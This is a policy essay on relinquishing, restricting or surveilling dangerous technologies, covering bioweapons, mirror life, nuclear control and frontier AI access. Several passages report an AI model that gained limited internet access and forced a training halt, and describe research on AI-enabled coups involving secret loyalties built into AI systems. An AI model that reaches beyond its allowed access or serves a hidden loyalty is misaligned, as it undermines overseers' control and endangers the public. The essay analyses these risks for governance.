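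Secrecy helps only for a while, because scientists in different places often make the same discovery. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 with help from spies in the American project, but Bostrom cites a historian's estimate that it would have built one without them within another year or two.

A ban broad enough to be safe usually also stops useful work. In July 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set out a ban on federal funding for experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in any of seven ways, if the results could seriously damage society. The ban is due to take effect in mid-November. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's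 *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects that the government had already suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who lose valuable work this way have a reason to oppose the ban or look for another funder.

Inspectors have to check that laboratories have stopped the forbidden work. If that work needs only ordinary equipment, they have to look almost everywhere, and giving up the technology starts to require the universal surveillance that it seemed to make unnecessary.

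A simple model shows how quickly small temptations add up. Suppose that 20 governments, companies or laboratories could develop a banned technology, and that each has a 1% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. The ban survives one year with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. Over 30 years, there are 20 × 30 = 600 separate chances for it to fail, so it survives with probability

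0.99^600 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. It is more likely than not to fail within four years. The other rows of the table change one or two of the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Actors who could break the ban | Yearly chance for each | Ban lasts 10 years | Ban lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 1% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Only three suppliers of an essential part | 3 | 1% | 74% | 40% |
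| Inspectors stop nine breaches in ten | 20 | 0.1% | 82% | 55% |
| Three suppliers, with inspectors | 3 | 0.1% | 97% | 91% |
| Almost nothing to gain from a breach | 20 | 0.01% | 98% | 94% |

A ban can last if the technology has a bottleneck that few people control, if inspectors can easily detect a breach, or if hardly anyone wants the product. Over time, cheaper equipment would add new actors, and a first breach would probably tempt others to follow. But a long record of compliance might make everyone less suspicious.

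A ban that eventually fails may still have been worthwhile. Even in the starting case, it has a 37% chance of lasting five years, which could be long enough to prepare a vaccine. A breach by a government also does not immediately put the technology in the hands of a murderer. N is no longer zero after the breach, but how quickly it then rises, if it does, depends on how well the government keeps its secret.

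### The Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty that followed Nixon's decision opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every state has joined. Joy called the American renunciation "a shining example of relinquishment". But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, broke it from the start.

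During the 1970s the Soviet government built Biopreparat, a network that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but was part of a secret biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, said that he and his colleagues had been convinced the Americans were secretly doing the same.

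The case fits the instability argument closely. Vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, so the Soviet Union could disguise a weapons factory as a vaccine factory. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had stopped making weapons. Governments tried for years to agree on an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

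The convention has done better at protecting against small groups. Most states have never built biological weapons, which leaves fewer stockpiles to steal from and fewer weapons scientists to recruit. There is no public evidence that terrorists ever obtained a weapon from the Soviet programme. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the convention, because many generals never found germs very useful on a battlefield, where they act slowly and may infect the side that releases them. The convention also permits defensive research, and the scientist whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked in a US Army laboratory that studied defences against anthrax.

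### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

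Conditions for the pause were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of the leading scientists knew each other, and many depended on the same public funders. Above all, the pause was short and everyone expected to get the research back, so complying delayed a scientist's work by only months. Competition soon put pressure on the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it.

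Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause their work to think. It is weaker evidence that they would give up a technology permanently, since the participants were looking for a safe way to continue. They also focused on accidents and set biological warfare aside, so their agreement was not a test of how to stop someone who wants to do harm.

### Mirror life

A better test of relinquishment, involving mirror bacteria, is now under way. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms have right-handed DNA, for example. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

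In December 2024, a group of scientists that included two Nobel laureates published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Immune systems, antibiotics, and the viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria might all fail against it. It would not necessarily starve either, because some bacteria can live on simple chemicals that have no mirror form, such as carbon dioxide, as BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) explains.

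Mirror life meets the conditions for a lasting ban better than almost any other technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them. Mirror bacteria do not exist and appear to have few uses. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to create them in ten to 30 years. Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. A ban on the bacteria could therefore allow most of the valuable research to continue.

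Deciding where the forbidden work begins is hard. Much of the argument concerns the ribosome, the structure in every cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. A mirror ribosome would make it much easier to produce mirror proteins, which may last longer in the body as drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists have already begun early work towards mirror bacteria, whereas BBC Science Focus says it knows of no group that is actively trying to make a mirror organism. The two may differ only because they define such work differently. Oehm wants the line drawn well before the final step, because even a small breach of a line drawn just before that step would put the world at risk.

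Governments and scientific bodies have so far issued more recommendations than bans. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no moratorium followed immediately.

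The American policy of July 2026 goes further by barring federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognize and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. But the policy does not prohibit privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work by American organizations. According to Huxiu, no government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September 2026. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American officials to start on legislation and treaties now because both take a long time. Other proposals include a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and a legal limit on the length of mirror DNA that companies may sell.

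Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses. He says several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. If he is right, a narrow ban on mirror bacteria would still do little harm, but a broad one that stopped work on mirror drugs would be a real loss. Researchers can test some of his claims without making mirror bacteria, by studying how immune cells and antibiotics act on mirror molecules.

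The ban holds for now mainly because nobody can create mirror life and hardly anyone wants to. That will become less reassuring as the technical barriers weaken. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers warn that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more kinds of people might try. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would not care that mirror bacteria have no commercial use. The main obstacle for such a person is the long list of unsolved technical problems, so a ban helps most if it persuades legitimate scientists to leave the most dangerous of them unsolved.

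### Artificial intelligence

AI is close to the opposite case, because so many people want it. Those who call for a stop worry partly that AI will escape human control, and partly that a capable enough system could give small groups, or almost anyone, the skills of a weapons expert. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

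*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how such a ban might work. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, would prohibit only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Companies could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which might be very capable but would remain under human control. This is fine-grained relinquishment in Kurzweil's sense. To enforce the ban, governments would strictly limit the computing that anyone may use to train or run a model. They could build some of those limits into the chips, because only a handful of companies make the specialized hardware.

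The chips are a bottleneck, which biotechnology mostly lacks, so this resembles the row of the table with three suppliers and inspectors. But the reward for breaking the ban would be enormous. Aguirre himself says that companies are competing for a large share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output, and governments see a possible military revolution. A fixed limit on computing would also weaken as programmers found more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that needs 100 times the legal limit today would fit under it in less than seven years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually be policing computers that are much more ordinary.

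Campaigners have also turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity. A court, unlike an open letter, can compel a company to stop. But a California order would not bind developers in China, and the companies it did bind would lose business to those developers. The lawsuit is weeks old, so this approach is untested.

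OpenAI is the only large AI company known to have stopped frontier training over safety in 2026, and it did so briefly and on its own initiative. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

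These pauses held for much the same reasons as the one before Asilomar. One organization made the decision, it could see whether its staff complied, and it gave up less than two weeks of work in September. The pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly when it wants to. A lasting ban would require it to stop for years without knowing what its competitors were doing.

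## Reserving dangerous technology for a trusted few

Under elite stewardship, only a small, vetted group may use a dangerous technology, but other people can share in what it produces. If the technology is useful, this gives people less reason to cheat than a ban would. Governments have handled nuclear weapons and the most dangerous germs this way for decades. In 2026, AI companies and the US government began to do something similar with the most capable AI models.

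### The case for fewer hands

The main argument for restricting access is that it leaves fewer potential attackers. If one in a million people with the technology would use it to attack, cutting the number who have it from a million to a thousand lowers the risk of an attack from 63% to 0.1%. Vetting that kept out nine in ten would-be attackers would lower the risk for the thousand further, to about 0.01%.

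Vetting also works much better on a small group. Suppose a check of records and references wrongly flags 5% of harmless people. Among 1,000 applicants for laboratory jobs, about 50 harmless people would have to find other work, which is unfair but bearable. Among ten million people, the same check would wrongly flag half a million, and the police would have to investigate them all to find perhaps ten attackers. An employer can also reject an applicant because of a mere doubt, but a decent state cannot lock someone up for that.

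Giving fewer people access to a dangerous technology also reduces honest mistakes. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a step alone and someone will probably take it even if it is very unwise. Suppose several laboratories have each worked out how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 23% with five laboratories and 92% with 50.

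Unlike relinquishment, stewardship keeps most of the benefits. For example, a hospital can use radioactive isotopes without owning a reactor. The stewards can also work on defences, which answers Max More's objection that a ban would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to everyone else.

Reserving a technology for a trusted few requires withholding something that others need to build or use it. Bostrom thinks restricting materials and equipment is an excellent way to reduce some threats, but that it fails when the ingredients are already widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in his thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons.

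### Nuclear weapons

In January 1946, the US government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants did much of the thinking. David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, led the board, and its members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

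The consultants rejected a plan under which each country would run its own nuclear industry and inspectors would check for bombs. Civilian and military work used the same uranium and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have had to judge a country's intentions, and every country would have suspected its rivals of hiding something. They concluded that this rivalry made inspection unworkable as the only means of control.

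They proposed to remove the rivalry by creating an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. Nations and their citizens would lose the legal right to do dangerous work, but could still do safe work such as medical research. Cheating would be much easier to recognize, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its own soil.

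The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the new authority. The Soviets rejected the plan and went on building their own bomb. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had worked on the American bomb favoured international control, but they no longer had much say.

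The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, was less ambitious. Five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

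In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa secretly built six bombs, took them apart, and then joined. The treaty is probably only part of the reason the number stayed low, because American allies had less need for their own weapons and bomb material is hard to make. But having nine nuclear arsenals instead of 25 leaves terrorists fewer places to steal from.

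The bargain was lopsided. The recognized nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory. Other countries accepted this partly because they feared their neighbours' bombs more than the great powers'. The Soviet Union had no such reason to accept the Baruch Plan, because the United States, the country it feared most, proposed to keep its own bombs for the time being.

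### Germs and DNA

Stewardship of biology works mostly through laboratories. Since the early 2000s, anyone in the United States who wants to handle certain dangerous germs and toxins has had to pass an FBI check for things like serious convictions and illegal drug use. For the most dangerous of these germs and toxins, laboratories must also assess a person's reliability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards.

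Bostrom expects closer screening of applicants for laboratory jobs to help most just after a dangerous discovery. For several years, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use the discovery, so screening could noticeably reduce the risk. After that, it would become easy enough for people who had never applied for such a job. Governments would have to use those years to prepare a more lasting safeguard.

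Bostrom also proposes restricting who can own machines that make custom DNA. Biologists often need such DNA, but the machines could help an attacker build a virus without obtaining a sample. He would have a small number of closely monitored companies make the DNA and send it to scientists, usually by post. Each company could check who the customer was and whether the order resembled a known pathogen.

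Many DNA companies already screen orders, mostly voluntarily. However, manufacturers also sell benchtop machines that let their owners make DNA themselves. Bostrom's proposal would therefore be much easier to adopt before such machines became common. It would also have to be international, because a customer turned away in one country could order from a company in another.

### Keeping AI from rogue actors

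Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that powerful states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so states should limit what terrorists are able to do. They think rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on this, as the United States and Russia did to secure Soviet bomb material after 1991, because neither side gains if terrorists acquire dangerous technology.

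The plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences and inspections, and would also use software that reports roughly where each chip is. AI companies would protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. The companies would also check who their customers are, so that a virologist with a good reason could use a model's full abilities but a new anonymous account could not.

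Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists from stealing AI models and employees from leaking them out of conviction. They don't aim for perfect secrecy, because they think keeping models from a superpower's spies would take years and would mean expelling many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They say that keeping AI from rogue actors is a temporary measure that gives society time to stockpile protective equipment and make power grids and other essential systems harder to attack.

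### Project Glasswing

A large trial of AI stewardship began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company wanted these organizations to find and repair their own flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted the company's reasons the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

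The early results support the idea of a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on just one partner could, in most cases, affect over 100 million people. By then, the model was finding flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them.

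Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need the best available hacking tools to protect themselves. Defending software may therefore require giving access to more people than stewardship can safely include. If 200 organizations each gave access to 50 employees, 10,000 people could use the model. With 300,000 organizations, 15 million could, and a group that large would almost certainly include some people who wanted to do harm.

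The most exclusive phase was short. On 9 June, about two months after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, the company had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

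### The US government steps in

Meanwhile, the US government was deciding whether to control access itself. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for AI companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. The government could take up to 30 days to review a model, mainly for hacking ability and other threats to national security, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

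Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. The government did not publish the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export controls, which normally govern the transfer of sensitive technology, to decide who may use a model.

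About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption covered named organizations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic's two models became available again on 1 July, Lawfare reported.

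The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects that the government imposed the kind of compulsory approval it had just disavowed, and with even less process. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that foreign customers may now hesitate to depend on American AI. If they turn to models from countries with looser rules, restricting American models would do less to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

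Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against licensing AI models because they thought that good safety practice changed too quickly and that most agencies lacked the expertise to keep up. They preferred to make developers partly responsible by default when someone used their models to cause great harm, which would give companies a reason to keep improving their safeguards. This would be less arbitrary than an unpublished order, but the threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe is a weak way to prevent one, since damages for millions of deaths would far exceed what any company could pay.

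### The insider

The most direct objection to reserving dangerous technology for a trusted few is that one of them may use it in an attack. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2010, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters and had acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

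Part of that evidence was genetic: the spores in the letters shared several rare mutations with spores from a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. It reported in 2011 that the genetic findings were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The council did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory.

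The council's reservation casts more doubt on the case against Ivins than on the objection to stewardship. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which only a limited number of laboratories held. Even if Ivins was not the attacker, the attacker probably had some connection to one of those laboratories.

If the FBI was right, the attack also shows how a steward's position can create a motive. Investigators believed that Ivins feared for the future of his vaccine programme and hoped that an attack would revive interest in it, a reason no outsider would have had. This casts doubt on the simple arithmetic, which assumes that a vetted insider is at most as dangerous as anyone else. If 3,000 people worked with such germs in an average year during the two decades before 2001, one attack in those 60,000 person-years would be a rate of about 17 in a million per year. A single case is a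 poor basis for any rate, and sending poisoned letters is very different from trying to kill millions. But the case is a reason not to assume that experts are less likely to attack than other people.

Defenders of stewardship can reply that the vetting was poor. A panel that reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that they contained enough to disqualify him from his clearance, if anyone had checked them. Closer screening, better inventories and a rule against working alone all lower the risk from each insider. However, the number of insiders grew after the letters, as the United States also responded by spending far more on research into defences against biological weapons. By the end of the decade, more than 10,000 people had approval to work with dangerous germs and toxins.

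The case also shows that nationality is a crude test of who can be trusted. Ivins was an American with a security clearance, and the order of June 2026 would not have stopped someone like him from using Anthropic's models.

An insider can also spread a technology without attacking anyone. In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs home and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. All of Khan's known customers were states, because buyers needed an industry to use the designs, whereas the buyer of a stolen AI model would need only computers.

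### Capture

A group that controls a powerful technology can also use it to take over the state, or lose the technology to people who do. Bostrom gives the example of the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, when the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch. Control had changed hands without any vetting, though the coup collapsed within days and nobody fired a missile.

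AI may make this danger worse. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and other helpers, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, argues that a leader with sufficiently capable AI might not need their help. The paper warns that AI systems in the army or government might be openly loyal to one leader, that someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, and that a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

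That last danger comes directly from stewardship, because stewardship is meant to create exclusive access. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and Davidson and colleagues describe systems more capable than those of 2025. But some exclusive access already exists. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than those they offered the public.

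Open access could also help people plotting a coup. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that as hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos spreads, a smaller group could disrupt a country's essential computer systems at a critical moment. If so, restricting such models would make some coups by outsiders harder, but it would not protect against a coup by the people who hold the restricted models.

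Davidson and colleagues would limit access without letting anyone hold it alone. Developers would share their most powerful AI systems with several independent bodies, including different parts of government, and outsiders would inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want firm rules against AI helping with a coup, whoever gives the instruction. These proposals partly conflict with the case for restricting access to as few groups as possible. Each additional group with access slightly raises the chance of a leak or an attack, but also makes it harder for any one group to dominate the others. A handful of groups that distrust each other is probably safer than one or a thousand, and some designs would also require several of them to agree before anyone could act.

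A government can also misuse a gatekeeping power without attempting a coup. According to the R Street Institute, the June order against Anthropic came three months into a legal fight between the company and the administration. In February, the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the government use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found in August that one such label was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another in September, HSF Kramer reported in November. Nothing public shows that the June order was also retaliation, but outsiders could not check because the government did not publish its reasons.

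### How exclusive access wears away

Another objection is that the trusted few cannot keep a technology to themselves for long. By late 2026, the best open-weight AI models were only months behind the leading closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the copies cannot be recalled. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, a period that has only just begun, and that some might release them without safeguards.

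One route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as much as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is a particular problem for stewards who sell access, because each answer they sell can help a buyer build a rival model. A model that only 200 vetted organizations can use is harder to distill.

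Even if nobody copied anything, rivals would catch up because training becomes cheaper. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then looked at families of models trained by the same methods, and found that ability rose by about 0.168 points each time the computing used in training grew by a factor of e, or roughly 2.7. Better methods were adding about 0.297 points a year without any extra computing. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability was therefore falling each year by a factor of

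exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train today, that hardware prices stay the same, and that the cost of training an equally able model falls by a factor of six each year. After three years, a rival could train one for $100 million / 6³, or about $463,000. A government can easily watch the few organizations that could spend $100 million, but many thousands of companies and wealthy individuals could afford $463,000. Aum Shinrikyo could easily have afforded it too.

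The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and their results ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold. It also puts the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold, which the last column of the table includes.

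| Yearly gain from better methods | Cost after three years, hardware prices unchanged | Cost with cheaper hardware as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $46 million |
| 3-fold | $3.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 6-fold | $463,000 | $211,000 |
| 50-fold | $800 | $360 |

The last row is hard to believe, and all the figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. A small group would also have to learn the better methods, and companies increasingly keep those secret. But even at half the central estimate, the stewards' advantage would shrink greatly within three years.

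Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a partial reply. As computing becomes more efficient, an "access effect" lets more people afford a given level of AI ability, while a "performance effect" lets the biggest spenders get more ability for the same money. The leaders therefore tend to stay ahead and discover dangerous abilities first. They can warn others and use their better models to build defences before weaker models spread.

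Reserving a technology for a trusted few works best where defence can keep up with attack. Two months of exclusive access can have lasting value in software, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers so strongly that a better model gives defenders little help. Someone planning a pandemic would need only a model good enough for the task, and that model would be just as dangerous even if others had a better one.

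### Choosing and removing the stewards

Stewardship also requires someone to decide who counts as trusted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, regardless of how it was governed or what it had done with its weapons. Five countries qualified, and the treaty contains no way to demote them. Members can amend it only if all five agree, so each can block its own removal.

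The 1946 plan stated that making its proposed authority accountable to the United Nations and to individual countries would take "extraordinary care and ingenuity", but left the details to later negotiators. Those details might not have saved the plan, but the Soviet government could hardly have been expected to give up its own programme without knowing who would control the authority.

So far, companies and the US government have decided who gets access to restricted AI models. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners using sensible criteria, such as how many people an attack on a partner's software would affect, but an organization it turned down had nowhere to appeal. The Commerce Department picked the "trusted partners" for Mythos 5. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, that the United States has enormous power to treat AI models as national-security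 assets but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models.

Some of this secrecy may be necessary, since a detailed explanation of why a model is dangerous could help an attacker. But secrecy also protects stewards from criticism. In the late 1970s, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few designated experts put subjects off limits allowed the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual. Bostrom cites the episode as an example of how someone who distrusts secrecy may decide alone to end it. Stewards may therefore keep dangerous details secret for longer if they explain their decisions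 as far as they safely can.

A scientist or customer is easier to remove as a steward than a company or government. A laboratory can take away a scientist's pass, and an AI company can cut off a customer within minutes if the model runs on the company's own computers. Fixed terms, published criteria and a right of appeal to an independent court would make such decisions fairer. Removing the company is harder, although the events of June 2026 showed that a government can do it almost overnight. Removing a government is harder still. Voters in a democracy can replace their leaders, but people in other countries have no vote and would be just as exposed if that government misused the technology or let it escape.

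## Watching everyone to stop attacks in advance

Once almost anyone can obtain a dangerous technology, governments can't effectively ban it or reserve it for a trusted few. They could still try preventive policing, which aims to catch attackers while they are preparing. Bostrom thinks such policing may be necessary against a Type-1 vulnerability, where a few willing people could devastate civilization.

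His argument for building such a system depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he says the case is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not recommend building one. The argument is also partly true by definition, because a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if ordinary policing and existing defences would fail to contain it. People facing a real technology might not know whether they needed mass surveillance or just a better vaccine.

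### The High-tech Panopticon

In the late eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the Panopticon, where a guard could look into any cell and the prisoners could never tell whether he was watching. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

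The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues, and no human sees most of the recordings. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police might arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would record whatever people typed and read.

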